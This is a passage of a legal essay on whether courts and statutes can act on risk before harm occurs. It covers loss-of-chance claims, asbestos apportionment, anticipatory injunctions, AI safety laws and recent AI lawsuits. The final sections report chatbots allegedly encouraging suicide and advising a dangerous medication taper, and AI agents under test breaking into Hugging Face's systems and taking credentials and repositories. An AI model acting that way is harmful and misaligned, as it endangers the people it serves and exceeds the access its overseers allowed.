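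In 2005 a manufacturer warned doctors that a sealing component in some of its pacemakers might degrade, which could make the battery run out early and without warning. Two German patients had theirs replaced, and their health insurer sued for the cost of the operations. Nobody had shown that either device was faulty. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that if products in a batch have a potential defect, a court may classify any one of them as defective without proof that it has the fault. The Court of Justice stressed that these patients depend heavily on their devices and are therefore entitled to expect a high level of safety.

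It also held that a replacement operation counts as damage from personal injury if it is necessary to overcome the defect. A third patient had an implanted defibrillator with a magnetic switch that could stick. The manufacturer had advised doctors to deactivate the switch, and the judges left it to the German courts to decide whether that would have been enough.

The ruling interprets the EU's 1985 product liability directive. A new directive governs products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and its preamble applies the same reasoning about batches to products such as life-sustaining medical devices. Both directives exclude damage to the defective product itself. The insurer could recover because surgeons had to cut into the patients to remove the danger, but a driver who pays a garage to replace a suspect airbag cannot claim the cost under either directive.

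## Claims valued by probability

When a court awards the cost of a scan or a replacement pacemaker, it can take the amount from a bill. There is no bill for a 2 per cent chance of disease, so to compensate someone for the risk itself, a court has to multiply the probability of the loss by its size. Courts already do this in several kinds of case, but nearly all the awards are for people who have already fallen ill or died.

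### Losing a chance of recovery

Suppose a patient has a 45 per cent chance of surviving cancer with immediate treatment, but his doctor carelessly misses it. By the time another doctor finds the cancer, the patient's chance has fallen to 15 per cent, and he dies. Under the ordinary rule his family gets nothing, because they must show that he would probably have lived with proper care, and his chance even then was only 45 per cent.

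A claim for loss of a chance avoids this problem by redefining the loss. The family claims for the 30 percentage points that the doctor's carelessness cost the patient, and the award is

(chance before − chance after) × full damages.

If full damages for the death would be $600,000, the family gets 30 per cent, or $180,000. These figures come from *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, the 2008 decision in which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted such claims.

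Kimiyoshi Matsuyama first saw Dr Birnbaum in 1995, complaining of heartburn. Birnbaum knew that his patient's background and smoking put him at high risk of stomach cancer, but he did not order a test that could have found it until May 1999. Matsuyama died that October. The jury found that he had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival when Birnbaum was first negligent, put full damages at $875,000, and awarded 37.5 per cent of them, or $328,125. This award assumed the delay had reduced his chance to zero, although some witnesses thought he still had up to 5 per cent. Subtracting 5 percentage points would have reduced the award to $284,375, but the defence had not objected in time.

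The judges insisted that they had not relaxed the rules of proof. A claimant must still show that the doctor *probably* reduced the patient's chance. They had changed the definition of injury, because they regarded a patient's chance of survival as part of his condition and as something of value. The state's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, says that losing this chance "counts as a real injury".

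According to the footnotes to *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, the highest courts of at least 20 states and the District of Columbia had accepted the doctrine before that decision, and those of ten states had refused it. The Massachusetts judges left open whether a patient who is still alive can claim. They cited *Alexander v. Scheid*, an Indiana decision from 2000, as allowing a claim before the final harm has happened. Indiana law therefore comes closer than Massachusetts law to compensating people for the risk of a harm that may never happen, though the claimant in *Alexander* was already a cancer patient.

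*Loss of Chance, Probabilistic Cause, and Damage Calculations* (2013) argues that the Massachusetts formula is wrong, and that courts in Indiana, Ohio and several other states have made the same mistake. One problem is that doctors can pay less than the harm they cause. If 100 patients suffer the same delay, 15 survive instead of the 45 who would have survived with proper care, so the delay kills 30 people and does $18 million of harm. But 85 of the patients die, and if each of their families gets $180,000, the doctors pay only $15.3 million. The total is right only if the 15 survivors are also paid, for a risk that did not materialise.

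### Why the House of Lords refused

Malcolm Gregg was still alive when the English courts dealt with the same question. In 1994 his doctor mistook a cancerous lump under his arm for harmless fatty tissue. The mistake delayed his treatment by nine months, during which the cancer spread into his chest. The lower courts understood that the delay had cut his chance of surviving ten years without disease from 42 per cent to 25 per cent. He lost in the House of Lords by three votes to two in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005).

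Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought the ordinary rule close to arbitrary, because a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60 per cent to 40 per cent can get damages, while one whose chance falls from 40 per cent to nothing can't. He also saw no reason for the law to protect a chance of staying alive less than a chance of making money, for which English courts already award damages. In 1911 a woman wrongly deprived of an interview in a beauty contest won damages without proving that she would have won a prize, and a solicitor who misses a deadline must compensate his client for the lost chance of winning a lawsuit.

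Lord Hoffmann's answer was close to Heidi Hurd's view of risk. He reasoned that the course of Gregg's disease had a definite cause, even if nobody could discover it, so the delay would either shorten his life or not. In law, the party with the burden of proof bears the consequences of not knowing. This argument is less convincing because English judges had already made an exception for asbestos cases.

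Lady Hale's practical objection was that a claimant who could choose between the two kinds of claim would ask for full damages when his chance had been better than even, and for a share when it had been worse. Suppose negligence destroys the chance of saving a leg for 100 patients who each had a 60 per cent chance and another 100 who each had a 40 per cent chance. The negligence causes the loss of 100 legs in all. Lady Hale used £100,000 as the value of a leg, which makes the harm £10 million.

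| Rule | Paid to the 60% group | Paid to the 40% group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages above 50%, nothing below | £10 million | £0 | £10 million |
| A share for everyone | £6 million | £4 million | £10 million |
| Full damages above 50%, a share below | £10 million | £4 million | £14 million |

The ordinary rule produces the right total here only because the two groups are the same size, and it gives the money to the wrong people. A clinic whose patients nearly all have poor odds would hardly ever pay, which is why the Massachusetts judges thought the rule failed to deter carelessness. The combination Lady Hale feared makes doctors pay £4 million too much. Massachusetts has roughly that combination, since jurors there consider the lost chance only if they find that the negligence did not cause the death. Giving everyone a share avoids both the overpayment and the failure to deter,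 but it would reduce the damages of many people who now recover in full, which Lady Hale thought was too great a drawback.

Gregg's survival caused a further difficulty. After a relapse in 1998, his expert put his chance of survival at 10 to 15 per cent. By the trial in 2001 the figure was 20 to 30 per cent, and Gregg then went another three years without a relapse. The trial judge had calculated that the claim, if allowed, would be worth 20 per cent of the damages for losing a cure that was certain. By 2005 Lord Phillips thought the delay had probably made Gregg's cure more painful rather than preventing it. He left open whether a court might award a share of the damages to a patient who had already suffered the bad outcome.

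Gregg might have recovered something for the extra pain, but his lawyers had claimed only for his reduced prospects.

Neither decision would help the 1,000 neighbours of the leaking plant, although their claims could be valued the same way, at 2 per cent of $500,000 each. The Massachusetts judges limited their ruling to medical negligence, partly because doctors keep good survival statistics and partly because a doctor undertakes to give each patient the best chance he can. Even Lord Nicholls would have excluded people exposed to something that might make them ill years later. The doctor's undertaking is the better reason for the limit, since there are good statistics on some toxic exposures too. The neighbours, unlike patients who go to a doctor to improve their chances, never asked the plant's owner for anything.

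### When nobody can tell who caused the illness

Probability can also decide how much each defendant pays when the harm is certain but who caused it is not. The cancer mesothelioma may start from a single asbestos fibre. A worker who breathed in asbestos at several jobs can't prove which employer's fibre it was, so under the ordinary rule he might lose against all of them even if every one had been negligent. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords made an exception that held an employer liable for the disease if it had materially increased the worker's risk of getting it. An employer responsible for 20 per cent of the exposure could have to pay all the damages, even though there was an 80 per cent chance that the fatal fibre came from somewhere else.

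In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords changed the amount each employer owed. Mr Barker had died of mesothelioma after three periods of exposure, one of them while he was self-employed. The judges held by four votes to one that each employer was liable only for its share, the law firm CMS reports in *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*. If full damages were £200,000, an employer responsible for 20 per cent of the exposure would pay £40,000. If the other employers had gone out of business without insurance, the family would get nothing more.

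To reach this result, the majority came close to saying that the risk *was* the damage. A court can divide the risk of a fatal cancer among several employers, according to how much asbestos each exposed the worker to, but it cannot divide the cancer itself. Lord Hoffmann therefore treated each employer as having caused a share of the risk. But an employer creates that risk on the day of the exposure, so if risk were damage in the ordinary sense, every exposed worker could sue immediately. In a message to other lawyers three weeks after the decision, titled *Barker v Corus*, Kramer (2006) observed that Lord Hoffmann avoided this by requiring the disease to have appeared.

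That condition is hard to explain if the risk itself was the harm, because the disease would then add nothing to the claim. *Barker* makes more sense as a way of dividing the damages for a disease. The Lords took much the same view of risk the following year in *Rothwell*, when they awarded nothing to men with pleural plaques whose employers had exposed them to the same danger.

Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma within months. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes each responsible employer liable for all the damages and leaves it to recover what it can from the others. The Act moved the cost of missing employers from sick workers to the remaining employers and their insurers. It applies only to mesothelioma, so an employer may still pay only a share of the damages for another disease within the exception.

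California had divided liability in a similar way in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed a tumour as an adult. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not tell which of them had made her mother's pills. The state's Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the pills.

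Suppose 100 women each suffer $1 million of harm from DES, and a company with 30 per cent of the market pays each of them $300,000. Its pills probably injured about 30 of the women, so the $30 million it pays in total is close to the harm it did, even though no individual award matches the harm it did to that woman. *Barker* has the same effect on an employer that exposed many workers. But Sindell had already had a tumour, and a healthy woman whose mother took the drug would have had no claim under the rule.

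### Paying for the risk alone

Under risk-based damages, everyone exposed would receive an amount equal to their expected harm, whether or not the harm followed. Each of the plant's neighbours would receive $10,000 soon after the leak.

American courts have usually refused to award damages for added risk, including in the cases brought by Patricia Lowe and the residents of Jackson Township. In the English case *Gregg*, Lady Hale gave a practical reason for refusing such damages. English courts normally decide liability and damages once and for all, so someone who accepted £10,000 for a risk could not claim again when he fell ill. To set the sum sensibly, the court would have to wait and see what happened, as courts already do. If courts allowed a second claim, the company could pay twice for the same danger.

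Scholars who favour these damages disagree about their purpose. Those who think risk is itself a harm can treat the payment as ordinary compensation, while Adar and Perry see it mainly as a way to make people take precautions. Their proposal would have let Michael Buckley, the pipefitter who feared cancer, sue over the exposure itself. Their position is more coherent because it does not depend on showing that someone who stays well has lost something, but it needs another reason to pay the claimant instead of the state.

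*Deterring Irresponsible Use and Disposal of Toxic Substances* (Love, 1996) argues that state legislatures should create claims valued by probability for toxic exposure, because a disease that develops slowly may appear only after the company responsible has closed or when nobody can prove what caused it.

Love's main example of weak deterrence is Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where an explosion in 1984 killed several thousand people at once. The claimants originally sought $3 billion, but the company settled for $470 million, and its share price rose by two dollars that day. This is good evidence that a company may take too little care when it expects to pay little for the harm it causes, but it does little to support claims for risk. Most of the victims had injuries that the ordinary rule recognises. They needed larger awards and cheaper access to the courts, and a right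 to sue over the risk would have given them neither. The argument from delay is better, because the ordinary rule can fail people with diseases that develop slowly even where courts work well.

At least one legislature has passed a statute on the subject. Love discusses the Toxic Substance Exposure Compensation Act of Guam, a US territory, as an example for other legislatures, but points out weaknesses in it. She suggests that a better statute should settle what counts as the injury, what counts as a breach, and how courts should calculate damages. The Guam Act shows that a legislature can address the problem, but not that claims for risk work in practice. Before relying on it, a lawyer would need to check the current Guam Code and look for reported awards.

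### Paying now and again later

When a claimant is already injured, an English court usually makes a single award that includes something for the chance of further harm, although the law also has a way to avoid guessing the probability. Suppose a careless driver gives a cyclist a head injury worth £50,000 in damages, with a 20 per cent chance of epilepsy, which would add another £200,000. The single award would be £50,000 plus 20 per cent of £200,000, or £90,000.

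The alternative is provisional damages, under section 32A of the Senior Courts Act 1981 (then called the Supreme Court Act 1981). The cyclist gets £50,000 now and can claim the other £200,000 if he develops epilepsy. The order names the disease and normally sets a deadline for the second claim.

If five cyclists have the same injury and one of them develops epilepsy, the expected total is £450,000 with either single awards or provisional damages. Single awards leave the cyclist with epilepsy £160,000 short and give the other four £40,000 each for epilepsy they never develop. With provisional damages, all five get what they have lost. An error in the 20 per cent figure also matters much less with provisional damages, because the court only has to be satisfied that there is a real chance of the disease.

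Provisional damages would be the natural remedy for someone with chemical scarring in her lungs who fears cancer. But if she develops cancer and returns to court, perhaps decades later, the defendant or its insurer must still be able to pay, and she must still prove that the original injury led to the cancer. Provisional damages would not help a neighbour with healthy lungs, because they add to an existing claim and he does not have one.

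## Acting before harm: court orders and safety statutes

Provisional damages, like other damages, would reach the plant's neighbours only after the leak. A neighbour who learns beforehand that the company has no valve would rather have one installed than be compensated later. For that, she needs either an injunction or an official with the power to act before the leak.

### What a court needs before it will act

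Lawyers call an order against threatened harm a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". The claimant must show that the harm is probable, too serious for money to put right later, and imminent enough to justify acting now.

A court may refuse an order because the feared harm is still years away. In the English case *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker feared that liquid from a heap of chemical waste upstream would eventually foul the river water he used. The judge required proof of both imminent danger and very substantial damage. He refused the order because the liquid would not reach the river for some years, and he thought somebody might find a way to make it harmless by then.

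The probability requirement is harder to meet, and American states word it differently. Illinois judges ask whether the harm is "highly probable". In a 2018 case about a proposed sand mine, the Wisconsin Court of Appeals rejected the mining company's argument that state law did not recognise claims over a future nuisance. The law firm Axley's *Appeals Court Addresses Anticipated Nuisance Claim in Frac Sand Case* reports that the judges found authority for such claims in two cases from 1903 and 1923, but only where a nuisance will "necessarily result".

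The plant without a valve has a one in four chance of leaking, which does not meet either test. The company is negligent in leaving the valve out, but the neighbours cannot make it install one.

Smith (2005) argues in *Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance* that judges should weigh the probability of an injury together with its size. Under that approach, the neighbours would have a good case. The burden of obeying the order should matter too. Fitting a valve is much less burdensome than closing the plant, so a judge could reasonably require less proof before ordering the valve.

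### Why nuisance works better than negligence

Adar and Perry explain why courts hardly ever use negligence law to order that a plant be made safe, even though negligence protects life and health. Because of the harm requirement, a claimant who wants an order before she is injured must show a high probability that harm will follow, which she can rarely do. They found no American law review article that even discussed injunctions in negligence claims. On their account, an earlier injury doesn't help either. If the plant leaks, makes a neighbour ill and keeps running without a valve, she can get damages for that leak but not an order to prevent the next one.

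Under one proposal, courts would presume in favour of an injunction when someone's physical safety is at stake and the defendant could take a simple, effective precaution. This limit seems sensible, because a judge can order a company to fit a valve and check that it has done so. An order telling a motorist to pay attention would add nothing to the law he is already breaking, and nobody could supervise it.

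Nuisance has always been more closely tied to injunctions. A private nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of land, and a public nuisance is an interference with rights that everyone shares, such as the right to safe streets. Smells, dust and noise can be enough to count as a nuisance. People who live beside a dangerous site can therefore often point to something already happening to them and ask the court to deal with the greater danger as well.

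Courts do not always order a proven nuisance to stop. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court let a cement plant keep emitting dust onto its neighbours' land, provided it paid them permanent damages. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The dissenting judge objected that the court was "licensing a continuing wrong". Judges facing a danger that has not yet hurt anyone also have to weigh the losses from stopping an activity against the harm to its neighbours, but with less evidence of the harm.

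### The landfill at Wilsonville

The best-known American order of this kind closed a chemical landfill. The site opened in 1977 on 130 acres, 90 of them inside the Illinois village of Wilsonville. The operator buried PCBs, cyanide, mercury, arsenic and pesticides there, mostly in steel drums, above a coal mine that had closed in 1954. The operator had permits from the state environmental agency, but the village, the county and the state's Attorney General sued, and the trial lasted 104 days.

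The feared disaster, a large escape of waste into the air or groundwater, had not happened. A professor of mining testified that the ground would subside into the old mine and open cracks through which water could reach the trenches. He poured green dye into a crack in the ground on a nearby farm, and within 25 minutes it came out in a trench about ten feet away. Two other scientists said that the buried chemicals might react with each other and explode or burn. The company's experts answered that any subsidence would be shallow and easy to repair, and one called a chemical reaction impossible. But the worst result from the company's own soil tests showed soil 700 times more permeable than the state agency's suggested standard.

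In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court agreed with the company that a threatened injury must be highly probable, but found that this one was. The court upheld an order to close the site, dig up all the waste and contaminated soil, and restore the land. The company's permits did not prevent the order, because the agency had relied on company data that the trial showed to be inaccurate.

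The case supports purely preventive orders less strongly than its reputation suggests. Trucks had spilled toxic liquid on the main street, and residents complained of burning eyes and nausea. The company did not dispute on appeal that this was already a nuisance, so the judges could say that only the damage lay in the future. Even so, the Illinois Appellate Court, which had upheld the same order earlier, called the questions "very difficult."

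The two scientists had said only that an explosion was "entirely possible", but the judges found a high probability of harm after considering several routes by which the waste might escape, including explosion, seepage, subsidence and flooded trenches. A claimant can show that harm is probable without showing that any one route is probable. If four independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. This calculation would overstate the risk at Wilsonville, where the routes were connected because subsidence would help to flood the trenches. The general reasoning is still useful for other hazards that could cause harm in several ways.

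Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the majority's test too rigid. He would have accepted a lower probability of harm where the possible harm is more severe, which is close to what Smith later proposed. The majority did not adopt his view, so the case can't be cited as holding that a small chance of harm justifies a court order if the harm is grave enough.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that digging up the drums to prevent harm could itself cause fires and release poisonous gas. The judges replied that the villagers had cited these hazards among their reasons for closing the site.

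Illinois courts have since applied the doctrine to more ordinary hazards. The Illinois State Bar Association (ISBA) summarises a case in which 13 owners and occupiers of farmland within half a mile of a planned sand mine asked for an order against it. Some of their allegations were too vague, but part of the claim was specific enough to survive an early attempt to dismiss it, because the mine's agreement with the village allowed round-the-clock operation and the use of explosives five days a week.

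### The lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, an experiment that they thought might destroy the Earth. CERN, a European intergovernmental laboratory, built and runs the collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash subatomic particles together. Sancho and Wagner feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or set off one of two other runaway reactions.

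The plaintiffs sued under a statute that requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions", rather than in tort. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Gillmor held that the collider was not such an action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 per cent, and had no vote at CERN. She dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and wrote that policy disagreements of this kind belonged in the political process.

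The federal appeals court in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held that Wagner lacked standing because he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear is not an injury. Even if he had shown a real injury, no order could have stopped the collider, because the US government did not control it and CERN, which did, had never been properly served with the lawsuit.

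Neither court decided whether the collider was safe, or how likely the end of the world must be before a judge may prevent it. The appeal court's decision is also not a precedent. *Sancho* therefore has very little authority on tort law. It is more useful as a list of problems the next claimant could face.

Tan, an editor of an American technology law journal, writes that the government argued Sancho's injury was not personal to him, because the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. This argument should not trouble her much. Neither decision adopted it, and it would make a danger harder to challenge the more people it threatened. The US Supreme Court has also accepted in other cases that an injury can be concrete even though many people share it.

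The requirement of a credible threat is a more serious obstacle, and federal courts still apply it to dangers much more familiar than black holes. In *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (June 2026), a federal court in California dismissed a suit over refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas, because the claimants had not alleged a credible threat that a "probabilistic harm" would materialise. The court allowed them to amend their complaint.

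If a claimant did reach the merits, the judge would have to choose a rule for very small probabilities. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, argues that the usual analysis of injunctions starts to break down when the alleged harm is the loss of the planet. A judge who required a high probability of harm would never act against an unlikely catastrophe. But multiplying the probability of harm by its size would restrict too much. A one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight lives, which would justify expensive precautions against any disaster that an expert considered even that likely. A claimant could stop almost any novel experiment by thinking of a terrible enough outcome.

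The number is also hard to trust. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that the case for the collider's safety changed over time. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the energies needed to make a black hole. Later theories suggested that this one might, and the case for safety then relied on other arguments, such as the expectation that any black hole would evaporate. The later arguments may well be better, but a judge who had accepted the first would have relied on an argument that physicists soon had to replace.

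Johnson suggests that judges examine how a safety assurance came about, including whether the theory behind it might be defective and whether the people behind it were biased. Nearly every possible expert witness on the collider had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in their own survival. His approach suits judges, who routinely assess the reliability of witnesses but can't be expected to settle questions in particle physics. It helps them judge how far to trust an estimate, but not what level of risk is too high.

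Society also loses when a court stops a safe activity. The collider has run for years without harming anyone, and in 2012 its physicists announced that they had found the Higgs boson, a particle they had sought for decades. An injunction in 2008 would have delayed or prevented that discovery.

Someone who sued to stop an American frontier developer from training a model would at least be suing a defendant the court had power over. She would still need to show a credible threat to herself and identify a tort whose elements covered it. The villagers at Wilsonville had soil tests, cracked fields and green dye as evidence. Evidence about a future AI system would probably resemble the evidence about the collider, with qualified experts disagreeing about something nobody has yet observed. Tests that showed a particular model doing something dangerous would make her evidence more like the villagers'.

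### Statutes that attach costs to a threat

Legislators can decide in advance how much danger justifies action, so that judges don't have to. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish three ways of making a company careful: requiring safety practices beforehand, penalising it for failing to follow them, and making it pay damages after harm. The first two don't depend on an injury, and environmental and consumer statutes have used them for decades.

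| Statute | Who acts | What triggers it | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Superfund law (1980) | The EPA, a state, or a private party that cleans up | A release or "threatened release" of a hazardous substance that causes someone to spend money dealing with it | Whoever paid for the clean-up |
| EU Environmental Liability Directive (2004) | The operator first, then a public authority | An "imminent threat" of environmental damage | The authority, for any costs it had to bear |
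| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An unfair practice that causes or is "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers | Usually nobody at first; the Treasury, if the company breaks a later order |

Suppose a tank at the chemical plant is corroding but has not leaked. Under the Superfund law, the EPA could drain it for $300,000 and bill the company without proving that anyone had been careless. A neighbour who reasonably paid for part of the work could also recover that cost if she followed the federal clean-up rules. She could not recover anything for having lived beside the tank, and federal appeal courts have refused to treat medical monitoring as a clean-up cost.

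The European directive requires a company to take preventive measures without delay and at its own expense when environmental damage is sufficiently likely "in the near future". If it does not, the authority can order the measures or carry them out and recover the cost. Operators of listed dangerous activities have this duty even if they are not at fault. The directive covers damage to protected species and habitats, water and land, and gives private people no right to compensation for damage or the threat of it.

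The FTC's standard covers a much wider range of businesses, but it applies only if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The meaning of "likely" is also disputed. LabMD, a medical laboratory, had exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network, and there was no proof that anyone had misused it. In 2016 the FTC held that a practice can be likely to cause substantial injury even when the probability is low, if the injury would be large enough. A federal appeal court overturned the FTC's order in 2018 because it was too vague to enforce, and did not settle what "likely" means. Justice Ryan and the majority at Wilsonville disagreed over much the same question of whether a large enough harm can make up for a low probability.

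The FTC cannot normally fine a company for a first breach of this general standard. It orders the company to stop, and the company can then face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each breach of that order. Consumers cannot sue under section 5.

### California's argument over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a bill that would have applied the same idea to AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. As first drafted, the bill let the state's Attorney General seek penalties for a breach even if no harm had occurred. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later breaches.

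Anthropic, one of the developers the bill would have covered, objected in a letter that July. It argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety for officials to prescribe the right precautions, and that rules written too early might block useful work without making anyone safer. It wanted companies to design their own protocols and face lawsuits if a catastrophe followed. Courts would then treat the quality of a company's protocol as evidence of whether it had taken reasonable care. Before any harm, the state would act only against a company that had no protocol, failed to carry one out, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

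The bill's supporters replied that liability after a catastrophe comes too late for its victims, and that a company has little reason to worry about damages beyond what its assets can cover. They wanted the state to be able to act before a catastrophe happened.

Anthropic had a good case on who should *write* the precautions, for the same reason that Shavell prefers liability where companies understand their risks better than officials do. Courts can also judge care case by case, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, while regulators struggle to keep up with a changing technology. Neither point explains why a company that ignores its own precautions should escape a penalty until someone dies. The supporters had the better argument on *when* the state should act, at least for disasters too large for the company to pay for.

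Wiener partly accommodated Anthropic by amending the bill to allow these penalties only when a breach had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, though the Attorney General could still ask for an injunction. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

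### Penalties for a breach that hurts nobody

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer largely decides what goes into the framework, as Anthropic had wanted. But if it ignores the framework, the state can penalise it without waiting for harm or an imminent threat.

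| Law | Date | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Can the public sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State Attorney General | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | No |

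Illinois' SB 315 also penalises the breach of a safety duty without requiring an injury. A lawyer should check the current text for its dates and amounts.

Under the European law, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while California's limit for one violation is $1 million. If following its framework properly would cost that developer $5 million, a single Californian penalty would be too small to make compliance worthwhile, though penalties for several violations could add up. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Of the powers in the three laws in the table, this is the closest to the order at Wilsonville.

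The penalties go to public funds and do not create a fund for victims, a gap that compulsory insurance could partly fill. Employees can sue under SB 53 if their employer punishes them for reporting certain dangers, but someone who is only exposed to the risk has no claim.

A breach may still matter to private claimants later. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. If a developer ignored its published framework and someone was then hurt in the way the framework was meant to prevent, the violation would help the claimant prove breach of duty. She would still have to prove that it caused her injury.

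## What can be claimed after an AI incident that could have been worse

California can now penalize a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, even if nobody was hurt. A private claimant must still show an injury, and in the AI lawsuits filed since 2024, the clearest injuries are deaths.

### Deaths and illnesses

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. That October she sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the trial judge let most of her claims go ahead, including negligence and product liability. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and four similar ones in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The settlement sets no precedent,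 and other families cannot use it to value their own claims because the parties did not publish the terms. Character.AI went bankrupt nine months later (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so a family that sues it now will have to compete with its other creditors.

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. The Hindustan Times' November 2026 round-up, *From murders to suicides*, includes the case but reports no verdict or settlement. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's argument that Adam misused the chatbot, broke OpenAI's terms of service, and had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11.

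If Adam would probably have died even without ChatGPT, his parents lose, however careless its design was. If he misused it, they might still win but receive less, because California divides damages according to fault. If a jury valued a death at $10 million and put 30 per cent of the fault on the user, the family would get $7 million.

The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts would be harder to use against the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, because they say he had no history of mental illness. They want damages and limits on children's access to ChatGPT until its safety is independently verified, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The limits would protect children who have not been harmed. The Habibs sued in a California state court. In federal court, they would have to show that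 they still faced the danger themselves to seek such an order.

The parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her medicine and that she died because she followed it. Causation may be easier to prove here than in a case about a teenager's conversations with a chatbot. A doctor can say what usually happens when a patient stops an epilepsy drug, but the effect of a conversation is much harder to establish. No court has ruled on the claim, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

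Each injured person has a separate claim, even when the injuries come from the same events. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates are suing OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate as a duplicate. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's.

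IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes suits by two living claimants, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them psychosis. Psychosis, if doctors confirm it, is a much firmer injury than fear or distress. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple is suing Google over what they call their 13-year-old daughter's "life-threatening obsession" with its chatbot, which they say coached her in planning suicide. Their claim will be strongest if they can show that she became ill, because the plan shows how much worse the outcome could have been but is not itself an injury.

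James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, may have no injury. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, the Hindustan Times reports. If Gates can prove that he swallowed something harmful, he has an ordinary injury. If the alleged plan was never carried out, he is in much the same position as a pedestrian whom a careless driver narrowly missed, and would have to base his claim on his distress.

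### What Hugging Face lost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reached internal datasets and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. It found no tampering with its public models.

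Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) said that its models also used accounts on four other services, but only read data on two of them.

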